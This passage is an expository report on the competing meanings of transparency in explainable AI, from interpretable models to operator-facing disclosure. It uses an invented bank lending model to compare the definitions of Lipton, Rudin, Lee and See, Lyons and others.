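# The meanings of transparency in explainable AI, and what each one requires to be disclosed

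## The word transparency and how its uses came apart

Researchers, engineers and lawmakers use the word transparency for several different properties of artificial intelligence (AI) systems and of the organisations behind them. The word has no settled meaning even within explainable AI (XAI), the research field that works to make the outputs or workings of AI systems understandable to people. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) concluded in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* that XAI authors use it inconsistently.

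Skraaning and colleagues work in human factors, the engineering and psychology of how people work with machines, especially in safety-critical jobs. Much of the field concerns the operator, the person who supervises a system or acts on its output while it runs. They wrote for a US Department of Energy programme on extending the life of nuclear power plants, which may one day use learning software that neither its designers nor the operators can follow. To see how computer scientists dealt with this problem, they turned to the XAI literature, where they found two uses of "transparency". Some researchers meant the disclosure of a system's goals, activities, inner workings and performance, which is close to the human-factors sense. Skraaning and colleagues gave *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) as an example.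 Others, such as Arrieta and colleagues, used the word only for models that are interpretable by design, meaning that a person can follow the model's own structure without a separate explanation.

The contrast is real, but the four-part list looks like Skraaning and colleagues' own summary. Mohseni and colleagues define transparent AI more briefly, as an AI-based system that provides information about its decision-making processes. That definition does not include goals or performance. Both appear in the foreword of the nuclear report, in a longer list of what an operator should be able to observe, so Skraaning and colleagues seem to have read the XAI survey with their own field's list in mind. The survey gives their reading some support, since one of its eight design goals is to let users judge how reliable and accurate a system is, which is a matter of performance. However, Mohseni and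 colleagues place that goal under trust, not transparency.

The survey's text shows a disagreement about whether transparency describes a model or a whole system. Mohseni and colleagues cite Arrieta and colleagues for the narrower use, but they prefer to separate a system's transparency from the interpretability of the model inside it. On their account, builders can make a system transparent either by choosing a simple model or by keeping a complex one and adding explanations.

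### An invented lending model

This report compares the meanings using one example throughout, a model that a bank uses to decide on personal loans. The bank, the model and all its numbers are invented.

A machine-learning model is a formula, sometimes an enormous one, whose numbers a computer has set by working through past examples. The lending model is a very small one. It takes an applicant's debt ratio (debt payments as a share of income), number of missed payments and years in the present job, and combines them into a score z:

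z = −2.0 + 3.0 × debt ratio + 0.8 × missed payments − 0.1 × years in job

A higher z means a riskier applicant. A second formula turns the score into a probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay:

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The bank refuses anyone whose probability of default is above 0.35, which corresponds to a z above about −0.62. Suppose an applicant has a debt ratio of 0.5, one missed payment and three years in the job. The debt ratio adds 1.5 to the starting value of −2.0, the missed payment adds 0.8, and the three years in the job subtract 0.3. This makes z equal to 0 and the probability of default 0.50, so the bank refuses the loan.

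Anyone with a calculator can repeat that. Now suppose the bank replaces the formula with a neural network, a model that passes its inputs through many layers of weighted sums and may use millions of numbers instead of four. The model is a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs, but its workings are either hidden or too complex to follow. Secrecy and complexity are different problems. If the bank kept the small formula secret, it would be a black box to the applicant, but the bank's own staff could easily understand it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) accordingly treats opacity as relative to the person looking, in a glossary it calls provisional because the field has no agreed one.

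A bank that uses a neural network can still try to explain its refusals. It might run a separate program that makes small changes to an applicant's details and records which changes affect the output most. XAI researchers call the result a post hoc explanation, because a separate method produces it after the model has given its output.

Several people have a stake in what the bank shows. The data scientists built the model. The loan officer is the operator, who reads the result and confirms or overrides it. The applicant and the financial regulator are outside the bank and see only what it chooses or is required to tell them.

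### How far the definitions differ

Published definitions lead to opposite conclusions about the lending model. In *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems*, Rosenfeld and Richardson (2019) define an interpretation as the representation of a learning algorithm's logic that a person receives. They call the connection between the algorithm and the interpretation transparent when the interpretation is both explicit, so that the intended user readily understands it, and faithful, so that its logic matches the algorithm's. The small formula is transparent to any reader comfortable with arithmetic, because the reader sees the same formula that makes the decision. The neural network with its explanation program has, in their terms, elements of interpretability but no transparency, however helpful the program may be. Under Mohseni and colleagues' definition, the same network and program can count as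 transparent AI.

*Explainable AI does not provide the explanations end-users are asking for* (2023) treats transparency as access to a system's internal mechanics, training and prediction process, mostly leaving aside whether the reader understands them. It counts a system as perfectly transparent if all its source code and training data are shared. A bank could meet that standard by publishing a neural network nobody could follow and every loan record behind it, but would fall short if it showed applicants its small formula and kept the loan records private. Defining transparency this way is attractive because an outsider can check whether the files are there, whereas understanding varies from reader to reader.

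Surveys of definitions do not always make terms clearer. Doran and colleagues described a model whose inner workings a person can see and whose mathematical mapping from inputs to outputs the person can understand. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) reports this as the group's definition of a transparent model. Rosenfeld and Richardson quote nearly the same words as the group's definition of interpretability. Both reports can be right, because Doran and colleagues consider an interpretable model to be transparent, but readers who relied on one survey would connect the description with a different term depending on which survey they read.

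*Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) contains the widest collection of definitions, with one from each of seven perspectives. In public policy, transparency means disclosing any meaningful information about consumer data in comprehensible language. In data collection, it covers collection methods and privacy policies, and in data processing, it covers how a company processes, stores and uses consumer data. For reproducibility, it means disclosing whatever researchers need to obtain the same performance from a system again. For intelligibility, it means presenting the system's functions and limitations in a form that stakeholders can grasp. For interpretability, it means giving an explanation that helps people understand how the system functions, and for fairness, it means disclosing how groups are represented and treated.

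Six of the seven definitions are about disclosure, and the seventh, interpretability, is about explanation. None requires a simple model. The bank could probably satisfy the entries on data collection and data processing without revealing any of the coefficients in its formula. Mei and colleagues cite only one or two works for each entry, so their table shows that the meanings coexist but not how common each one is. They conclude that "transparency" has too many senses to state a policy aim or a technical claim by itself, and that people who use the word talk past each other.

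Word counts from researchers' definitions support the same conclusion, though less directly. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 articles containing 121 user studies and sorted the key words in their definitions under five headings: where people need an explanation, why, for whom, what it contains and how it acts. "Transparency" occurs eight times in the definitions of XAI, where the reviewers placed it under "why". It is not among the main key words for "explanation" or "explainability". In these definitions, then, transparency tends to be a goal of XAI, and the reader has to guess what would count as achieving it.

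Definitions are scarce for related terms too. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) examined 617 XAI papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method, while 11% formally defined what the explanations were meant to achieve. The researchers used a language model to read the papers, and its answers matched theirs 88% of the time on 25 questions they answered by hand. The percentages are therefore approximate, but the gap between them is too wide for that to matter much.

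People who do similar work for the same employer also mean different things by transparency. In *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 employees of one large technology company who had built systems of several AI agents working together. For some, transparency meant telling users what a tool cannot do. One thought it was too early to aim transparency at general users and wanted developers to see the inner workings so they could find bugs. Others talked about audit logs, or about publishing enough for someone else to reproduce the system. Thirteen interviews cannot show how common each view is, but they make it hard to attribute the confusion to differences between disciplines.

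### Seeing as a picture of knowing

The word "transparency" has so many uses partly because of the metaphor behind it. Larsson and Heintz (2020), in *Transparency in artificial intelligence*, connect it to a metaphor that Michael Reddy described in 1979, in which knowing is seeing. English speakers use the same metaphor when they see a point, ask for clarity or shed light on a question. Because people value knowledge, transparency sounds good even before anyone has settled what it covers, and "black box" sounds bad for the same reason. Larsson and Heintz argue that these associations affect debates about regulation. Their paper is conceptual and doesn't measure this effect, but the effect would help explain why transparency was the most common principle in a count they cite of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines.

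They also searched the Web of Science, an index of scientific journals, for the word. Very few publications used it until 1970, but the number climbed from 1990 to almost 7,000 a year by 2018. These counts presumably include many papers about materials that let light through, since physics has the most publications, with almost 17,000, and materials science and optics also rank high.

A pane of glass shows what is behind it but goes unseen itself, so the metaphor of transparency could be applied to a technology in two ways. XAI researchers who use "glass box" to mean a model that is interpretable by design put the AI behind the glass, where its mechanism can be seen. Engineers of remotely controlled machines treat the technology as the glass, so that the operator sees the distant task and not the technology. Skraaning and colleagues call these seeing-into and seeing-through transparency,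 and regard them as opposites.

The comparison to a window is misleading in one respect, because anyone who describes a complicated AI system has to select what to show. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), a study of AI systems that gather and surface knowledge inside companies, points out that deciding what information to make visible can mean concealing other information. If the bank puts the applicant's debt ratio at the top of a refusal letter, the missed payment appears lower down or is left out.

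### Four meanings

Transparency has four main meanings, which differ in what someone shows, to whom, and for what purpose.

Many machine-learning researchers call a model transparent when it is simple enough for a person to follow, so that the person can check how it reaches its outputs. Human-factors engineers use transparency to mean making an automated system's goals, inner workings and performance visible to the operator, who has to know when to rely on the system and when to step in. Engineers of remote control and computer networks call technology transparent when it works so smoothly that users do not notice it and can concentrate on their task. Lawmakers, and many who study the governance of AI, use transparency to mean information that a developer or deployer gives to regulators, affected people or the public so that they can protect their interests and hold the organisation responsible.

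Transparency means different things in XAI and in governance, which is easy to miss because people in both fields talk about opening black boxes. Larsson and Heintz describe the XAI notion as narrower and closer to the model than what the European Commission's expert group on AI asked for in 2019. They also mention a report on "algorithmic transparency" in which algorithms are only one of seven matters to address, alongside data, goals, outcomes, compliance, influence and usage. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) rates companies by the information they share about their large general-purpose models, and mentions the XAI use of the word only in a footnote.

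The lending model can be transparent in one of these senses but not in the others. If the loan officer's screen displays the formula but not how often its predictions have been wrong, the officer can follow the model but doesn't know how well it performs. If the software applies the refusal rule in the background, the officer notices only that some applications never arrive. The technology is then transparent in the network engineers' sense, but the officer and the applicant know nothing about it. A full technical file at the regulator's office would not give the officer or the applicant the missing information in either case.

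There is evidence that the division should not be overstated. Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, surveyed 250 end-users of generative AI, 94 people who build AI products and 56 policymakers or policy experts. When asked what matters in using AI tools, all three groups put accurate output and the privacy of their personal data first. Smith and colleagues infer that the groups do not differ fundamentally on what transparency means and what it is for.

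The second half of that inference is better supported than the first. Respondents chose goals from a fixed list and rated 13 features, including source citations, confidence indicators, independent audits and privacy policies. The features did not include a model simple enough to follow or unobtrusive technology, so respondents could not have shown a preference for either. Even so, builders were more likely than end-users to prioritize understanding how the system works, end-users rated citations and sources higher than the other groups did, and policymakers gave higher ratings than the other groups to information about training data. People can agree that they want accurate and private systems but disagree about what a bank would have to show them.

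## Transparency as a model that a person can follow

Many machine-learning researchers treat transparency as a property of the model itself. If the bank replaced its small lending formula with a neural network, these researchers would call the network opaque no matter what the bank published alongside it.

One advantage of this view is that a person who reads the formula sees the calculation that decides the loan, whereas a post hoc explanation may not match what the model computed. The formula also covers every possible applicant, so a regulator can look for bad decisions before the bank makes them. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, adds that builders can show directly that a model is transparent in a stated sense, while anyone who offers post hoc explanations has to say what they are for and give evidence that they achieve it.

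A model that people can follow is also easier to correct and to combine with what they already know. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The score does not depend on how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for the seriousness themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know that the score leaves it out. If they could read the model, they would see the omission. COMPAS also requires more than 130 entries per person. If 1% of entries are wrong at random, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

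### Lipton's three senses

Lipton found that researchers who call a model transparent may be referring to the whole model (simulatability), its parts (decomposability) or the algorithm used to train it (algorithmic transparency). Each sense suggests a test of whether a model is transparent.

Simulatability concerns the whole model. A model is simulatable if a person, given the inputs and the model's numbers, can work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that a decision tree, in which a series of questions leads to an answer at the end of each path, can be large even when each prediction takes few steps. A tree with 1,024 endpoints may need only ten yes-or-no questions to reach any one of them. A loan officer using such a tree could check a single decision in a minute, but could not keep the whole lending policy in mind. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability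 may need two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the work involved in a single prediction.

Decomposability requires that every input, number and step in a model have a meaning that can be stated in plain words. A model fails this requirement if its inputs are anonymous codes or elaborate combinations of other measurements, even if its arithmetic is simple.

Algorithmic transparency concerns training, the process that sets the model's numbers. A model has it if someone can prove that training will settle on a single solution, even for data nobody has seen yet. Such proofs exist for linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, but not for deep neural networks, although their training methods work well in practice. Such a proof matters to a bank that retrains its model every month without anyone checking the result.

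Lipton observes that humans pass none of these tests. For example, a loan officer who decided cases by judgement before the bank had a model was not transparent in any of Lipton's senses.

### Working the lending model by hand

The lending formula is a logistic regression, a linear model whose score a second formula turns into a probability. The bank refused the applicant in the earlier example, whose probability of default was 0.50. To find out whether the one missed payment mattered, take it away and repeat the calculation:

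z = −2.0 + 3.0 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.8

probability of default = 1 / (1 + e^0.8) ≈ 0.31

This is below the bank's limit of 0.35, so the bank grants the loan. By the same arithmetic, the applicant would also qualify with the missed payment still on record if the debt ratio fell to 0.29, or if they had been in the job for a little over nine years.

The formula is simulatable because a person can do the whole calculation in a couple of minutes. It is also decomposable. The weight of 0.8 means that each missed payment multiplies the odds of default (the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment) by e^0.8, or about 2.2. The formula is also algorithmically transparent, as long as no input duplicates another. Lipton reports that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and cites interpretability as a reason. The models' inputs include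 a debt ratio and the number of late payments.

### What happens as the model grows

Suppose the bank expands the formula from three inputs to 500, many of them correlated, such as missed payments over the past six, twelve and twenty-four months. The model is still linear and the arithmetic is no harder, but at ten seconds to multiply and add each input, scoring one applicant by hand takes almost an hour and a half. A person who finished the calculation would have a score but little idea of how the inputs worked together.

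The correlations make the weights hard to interpret too. If two inputs had the same value for every past borrower, weights of 0.8 and 0 would give exactly the same scores as 0.4 and 0.4, or 2.0 and −1.2. A reader who saw the last pair would conclude that missed payments on the second count make a borrower safer. Rudin notes that correlated inputs can lead to very different linear models that perform equally well. Weights can also change sign when the builders add or remove other inputs. In Lipton's example, vaccination may appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

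Duplicated inputs also allow many sets of weights to fit the data equally well, so a single solution is no longer guaranteed. The bank can get one by penalising large weights during training, but the split of the 0.8 between the two inputs then reflects the penalty rather than anything about borrowers.

An ensemble of 1,000 trees, which combines their results, causes different problems. If each tree asks four questions, a person would have to answer 4,000 questions to simulate the decision on one applicant, which nobody will do. Each question still has a plain meaning, such as whether the debt ratio is above 0.4. But the debt ratio may appear in hundreds of trees with different limits, and no single part shows its overall effect. The bank's staff could describe how the computer grows the trees, but they usually could not prove that it found the best ones, because common methods choose one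 question at a time. Rudin criticizes the usual ways of growing a single tree for the same reason.

A tree with two tests could also decide the loan. It rejects applicants who have missed a payment and have a debt ratio above 0.3, and approves all others. Like the formula, it rejects the applicant in the example but would approve the loan without the missed payment. It is much easier to follow than the linear model with 500 inputs. Lipton concludes that linear models, rule lists and trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that large ones could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

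Rudin describes a type of model that can grow without making individual decisions harder to follow. The model is a set of rules, any one of which is enough to refuse an applicant. One rule might be a short credit history together with a bad past account, and another might be at least four bad past accounts. Even if the model has hundreds of rules, the bank needs to show a refused applicant only one that applied. The applicant can then check the decision completely, but a regulator who wants to understand the whole policy still has to read hundreds of rules.

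### Which models researchers count as transparent

*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019) is the survey that Skraaning and colleagues used as their example of the narrow meaning of transparency. It defines a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself, and it adopts Lipton's three senses as levels of transparency. Each level includes the ones below it, so a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent.

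Lipton did not rank his senses in this way, and the ranking works only if simulating a model requires more than calculating its output. A person can follow a small decision tree that tests whether "input 7" is above 3.2 without knowing what input 7 is, and therefore without understanding what the test means. Such a tree passes Lipton's test for simulatability but fails his test for decomposability.

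The survey also changes the meaning of algorithmic transparency. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe it as the user's ability to understand how the model gets from its input to its output, whereas Lipton was concerned with training. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) gives k-nearest neighbours as an example of the newer meaning. This method finds the past cases most similar to a new one and predicts the same result. Its procedure is clear, but so is a neural network's if clarity only means knowing which calculations it performs and in what order. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues return to Lipton's point about training to explain why deep networks are not algorithmically transparent.

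They count six families of models as transparent: linear and logistic regression, decision trees, k-nearest neighbours, rule-based learners, generalized additive models and Bayesian models. (A generalized additive model adds up a separate curve for each input, and the lending score is the special case in which every curve is a straight line.) They list five families that need post hoc explanation: tree ensembles, support vector machines and three kinds of neural network. Post hoc techniques include verbal explanations, pictures, similar examples, simplified copies of the model and scores for each input's importance. Under this scheme, these techniques can make a neural network explainable but not transparent.

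Sorting models by family is a problem because a model's size strongly affects whether a person can follow it. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recognise this within the transparent families, noting that a decision tree stops being simulatable as it grows and eventually stops being decomposable. Yet in their table they still class such a tree as transparent, along with a logistic regression with 500 inputs, but not a compact network with several layers.

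Researchers who use the same three senses also sort the model families differently. *Explainable AI* (2021) puts support vector machines among the transparent methods. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) assigns each method to the sense it mainly satisfies. It places decision trees under simulatability, linear and additive models under decomposability, and k-nearest neighbours under algorithmic transparency.

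### Whether a model that people can follow is less accurate

If the bank can only have a transparent model by accepting more mistakes, more of its customers will be wrongly refused loans or given loans they cannot repay. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues accept that performance and transparency trade off against each other. Lipton warns that doctors' trust in a simple model may get in the way of better health care, and says that anyone who gives up predictive power should have a good reason.

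Rudin calls it a myth that there is necessarily a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. Her claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful inputs, such as a table of loan records. In a project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by interpreting the results, finding errors in the data and trying again. Its most accurate models had few, meaningful inputs.

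Her best-known example compares COMPAS with a list of three rules produced by the CORELS algorithm. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two models had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions.

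This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weaker evidence about complex models. Rudin herself says that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model and would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a short public rule list can match a long secret questionnaire. She supports the broader point with other studies of recidivism, in which standard and interpretable machine-learning methods were about equally accurate.

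Rudin's credit example is closer to the lending model. In 2018 FICO ran a competition that required entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models predicted default just as well as black boxes. Her group entered an additive model that people could follow as a whole, and it won the FICO Recognition Prize.

She also offers a theoretical reason to expect such results. A finite dataset usually allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, which she calls a Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model that a person can follow. Rudin presents this as a hypothesis. Even if it is right, it implies only that a good simple model exists, and finding it may take a lot of computation. CORELS searches for the rule list that minimises

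share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. With λ at 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The method therefore does trade accuracy on past cases for brevity, although a longer list that fits the past better may be no better at predicting new cases.

Other researchers have found that interpretable models are less accurate, though often only slightly. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites Hand's finding that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 bio-pharmaceutical tasks, in which opaque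 ensembles were more accurate than interpretable models, but by a limited margin. It also describes a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. That study only partially supports Rudin, because it also found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

*XNNTab* (2025) gives more detailed figures. It introduces a neural network for tabular data that its designers classify as fully interpretable. They tested it on seven datasets against logistic regression, decision trees and three black boxes: a random forest, boosted trees and an ordinary neural network. The scores below are macro F1, a measure of classification performance that counts rare and common classes equally and has a maximum of 1. The letters are the designers' dataset codes.

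| Dataset | Best of the three black boxes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.782 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.915 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.476 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On the first four datasets, the better of logistic regression and the decision tree comes within 0.04 of the best black box. On GE it is 0.19 behind, and logistic regression does very badly on the last three. Rudin's claim fits some of these datasets well and others poorly. The new network comes within about 0.02 of the best black box on six of the seven, but its designers produced the comparison. Rudin complains that researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than competing ones, and this applies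 equally to people who design interpretable models. *Beyond Black-Box Predictions* (2025) is open to the same complaint, since it reports that its own interpretable network performs about as well as the black-box counterpart.

Interactions between inputs may explain some of the variation. A missed payment might matter much more for someone with high debts than for someone with low ones, but a basic additive model adds the same amount to the score in both cases. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) says that additive models lose performance on data dominated by interactions among many inputs, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. It also says that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tabular data. The bank's most accurate black box might therefore be an ensemble of trees.

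The largest recent comparison, in which Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, does not settle the dispute because it compares these methods only with one another. When the task was to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines (a modern kind of additive model) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, were usually best. When the task was to assign cases to one of two classes, as in predicting default, no method was consistently ahead, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably indicate which would do best. A bank disappointed by one interpretable method would therefore have little reason to give up on the rest. Methods that explicitly searched for small models took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

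The term "interpretable" also becomes looser as models become more capable. Rudin allows its meaning to vary by field, and her example from image recognition is a neural network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of training images. It is about as accurate as the networks it was built from. A person can follow the final comparison, but the layers that measure similarity are still a deep network that nobody could work through by hand. Billa and colleagues classify explainable boosting machines as decomposable and not primarily simulatable. Someone who wants high accuracy may be able to have a model whose parts make sense, but not one that a person can calculate.

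The evidence supports Rudin's claim that a trade-off is not inevitable, but one may still exist, so the bank has to check on its own data. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* recommends starting with a simple model and measuring what each increase in complexity adds. Rudin suggests, as the milder of two possible rules, that organisations introducing a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. The bank would then have to decide how much the difference matters. One percentage point less accuracy means 1,000 more wrong decisions in every 100,000 applications. Some organisations will accept lower accuracy. The magazine Nautilus, for example, describes an insurance company that chose a rule-based model over a more accurate neural network because its staff could relate to it better.

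### Who has to follow the model, and what it leaves out

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explainability relative to an audience, but define a transparent model as one that is understandable by itself. Their discussion of logistic regression makes the second definition hard to maintain. They classify the method as needing no post hoc explanation, but say that non-experts may need one, usually a visualisation. They cite a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly in 10% of cases when given probabilities, and in 46% when given natural frequencies such as 31 borrowers in 100.

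Simulatability depends on who is simulating the model. A data scientist can easily calculate e^0.8, while an applicant may not know what e is. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) likewise says that the simplicity required depends on the user. Lipton accepts that a "reasonable" time is subjective but argues that human limits restrict the disagreement to a few orders of magnitude. Those limits are enough to rule out a network with millions of weights for everyone, but they don't settle whether a formula is simulatable if the data scientist finds it trivial and half the applicants cannot use it.

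There is no standard way to measure simulatability either. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes an experiment that recorded how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output. Its own survey used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would produce. Both methods measure how well a particular group of people can predict a particular model's output. A bank could reasonably make the test objective by choosing a reference reader, such as an adult with school arithmetic, a calculator and ten minutes, but the definition would then have to name its audience. Skraaning and colleagues point out that XAI researchers originally meant both interpretable models and post hoc explanations for AI developers, so the developers' abilities may have served as the unstated standard.

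A model that anyone can follow may still be a bad one, and reading it may not reveal this. Suppose the lending formula gives each of 1,000 applicants a 0.31 probability of default. About 310 of them should default, but if 450 did, the formula would look the same. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues list ways to check a logistic regression, including whether its predicted probabilities match what happened, but these checks need records of actual borrowers, which the loan officer who has only the formula lacks.

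The formula also leaves out the bank's purpose. It does not show whether the bank wants to predict default within a year or over the whole loan, or why the limit is 0.35, which depends on how the bank weighs lost business against unpaid loans. Purpose can determine whether a model is safe to use at all. Lipton describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia that gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the predictions to decide who needed urgent care, asthma patients would have received less of the treatment that had kept them alive. Someone reading the model could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but would recognise the danger only if they knew how the hospital intended to use the predictions.

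## Transparency as telling the operator the system's goals, inner workings and performance

Human-factors researchers focus on the person who has to act on a system's output. A doctor could have read every number in the pneumonia model and still misused it, because the numbers did not show what the predictions were suitable for. Seeing-into transparency, the human-factors sense of the word, also covers information about what a system's output is suitable for. Skraaning and colleagues' list of what an operator should be able to observe includes a system's goals, inner workings, performance, responsibilities, capabilities, activities and effects.

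The argument for this kind of transparency is that operators have to accept or reject an output before anyone knows whether it is right. A loan officer who confirms every refusal adds nothing to the lending model, and one who overrides refusals at random makes the decisions worse. The bank needs calibrated reliance, where the officer relies on the model when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong. To do that, the officer has to know what the score is meant to predict, how the model arrived at it and how often similar scores have turned out to be right. The formula shows only how the model arrived at the score.

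Operators also know things that a system leaves out. Suppose the officer finds that the applicant's one missed payment was the bank's mistake. An officer who has the formula can repeat the calculation without the missed payment, find that the applicant qualifies and approve the loan. If the screen showed only the word "refuse", the officer would not know whether the mistake had affected the decision.

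### Purpose, process and performance

Much of the later work builds on a review by Lee and See (2004), *Trust in Automation*. They argue that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complex, or its circumstances too unpredictable, to understand completely. People misuse a system when they trust it more than its capabilities justify, and leave a useful system unused when they trust it less.

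An operator's trust can be right on average but still be a poor guide, so Lee and See add two requirements. Trust should have good resolution, meaning that differences in a system's capability produce matching differences in trust. It should also be specific to the part of the system in use and to the current situation. A loan officer might reasonably trust the lending model for people with steady salaries but not for the self-employed, and trust it less at the start of a recession. An officer told only that the model is "85% accurate" cannot make these distinctions.

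Lee and See name three kinds of information on which trust can rest:

- Performance is what the automation does, including its current and past operation, its reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals.
- Process is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation.
- Purpose is why its designers developed it, and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

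They took these categories from research on industrial automation and compared them with accounts of trust between people, in which goodwill corresponds to purpose. A machine has no goodwill, so they treat its purpose as its designers' intentions.

People also infer one kind of information from another. An operator who has watched a machine work well for months may assume that its method is sound, and one who knows what the designers wanted may assume that they achieved it. Such guesses can be wrong, and Lee and See warn that trust based on only one kind of information tends to be fragile. Some of the experiments they review show why operators need to know more than an average success rate. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error, and people continued to rely on faulty automation if they had known about the fault beforehand. If the lending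 model always overstated the risk by the same amount, an officer who knew this could allow for it.

Their advice to designers includes showing how past performance varied with the situation, displaying a system's intermediate results and training operators in its intended use. They also recommend simpler algorithms, which is similar to Rudin's advice but for a different reason. A simpler system may lead to better decisions than a complex one that is more accurate alone, because its operator can tell when to rely on it. The bank should then compare how well the officer does with each model, as well as how well each model does alone. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019) also recommends evaluating the person and the machine as a single working system.

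Lee and See cite studies in which people's trust depended on colours, layout and photographs, which had no obvious connection with what the system could do, and they do not claim that information alone is enough. They tell designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust. For example, if a bank makes a weak model's screen look more authoritative, its officers will trust the model more and make worse decisions.

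### What a robot's operator needs to know

Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, complained that researchers had mostly limited transparency to explanations of a robot's behaviour. He proposed a wider account for people who supervise robots, particularly military ones. It covers what the operator needs to know about the robot and about the information the robot has about people.

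He calls the first part robot-to-human transparency and divides it into four "models". The intentional model covers why the robot exists and how it should treat people, including whether it may ever override a human order. The task model covers the robot's current task, its goals and progress, its capabilities and its errors. The analytical model covers the principles the robot uses to make decisions, and the environment model covers the terrain, weather, threats and time limits the robot has detected.

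Lyons's example of a search-and-rescue robot shows why operators need more than one kind of information. Suppose the robot hovers over one spot for a long time. This is normal if it is checking a victim for signs of life, but something has probably gone wrong if it should be returning to base, so the operator needs to know its current goal. Suppose also that the robot chooses where to search by combining satellite pictures with data from ground sensors. An operator who knows this can take over the navigation after learning that someone has tampered with the ground sensors. Finally, the robot's sensors may detect signs of life less reliably in mountains, and an operator who knows this can send a human search party instead.

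The other part of Lyons's account, robot-of-human transparency, has no counterpart in most XAI research. Under the teamwork model, the robot shows operators which tasks are theirs, which are the robot's and how independently it is working. The human state model covers what the robot has detected about the operator's workload, emotions and fatigue. If a robot proposes to take over more of the work because its operator is overloaded, the operator has to know what it measured to judge the proposal. Similarly, if the bank's software tracked how fast officers worked and sent fewer cases to those who seemed tired, the officers would want to know, although the tracking has nothing to do with how the model scores applicants.

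Lyons and Havig later described the aim as shared awareness and shared intent between people and machines. Mueller and colleagues collect similar rules for "team players" from research on teamwork. Under these rules, an intelligent agent must signal its status and intentions, behave predictably and accept direction. In this literature, an agent is a robot or piece of software that responds to its surroundings and acts with some independence.

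Lyons also points out that disclosure can happen in training as well as on the operator's screen. Training suits information that seldom changes, such as a robot's purpose and the principles of its analysis. The bank could teach its officers once what the model predicts and keep the screen for facts about the applicant. Lyons advises caution about studies in which novices use a robot only briefly, because a deep understanding of the robot could change how people see it and rely on it.

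### Three levels of agent transparency

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model is the best-known attempt to turn these ideas into instructions for designers. Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2014 for people working with military agents, and according to Skraaning and colleagues, it dominated human-factors research on transparency for more than five years.

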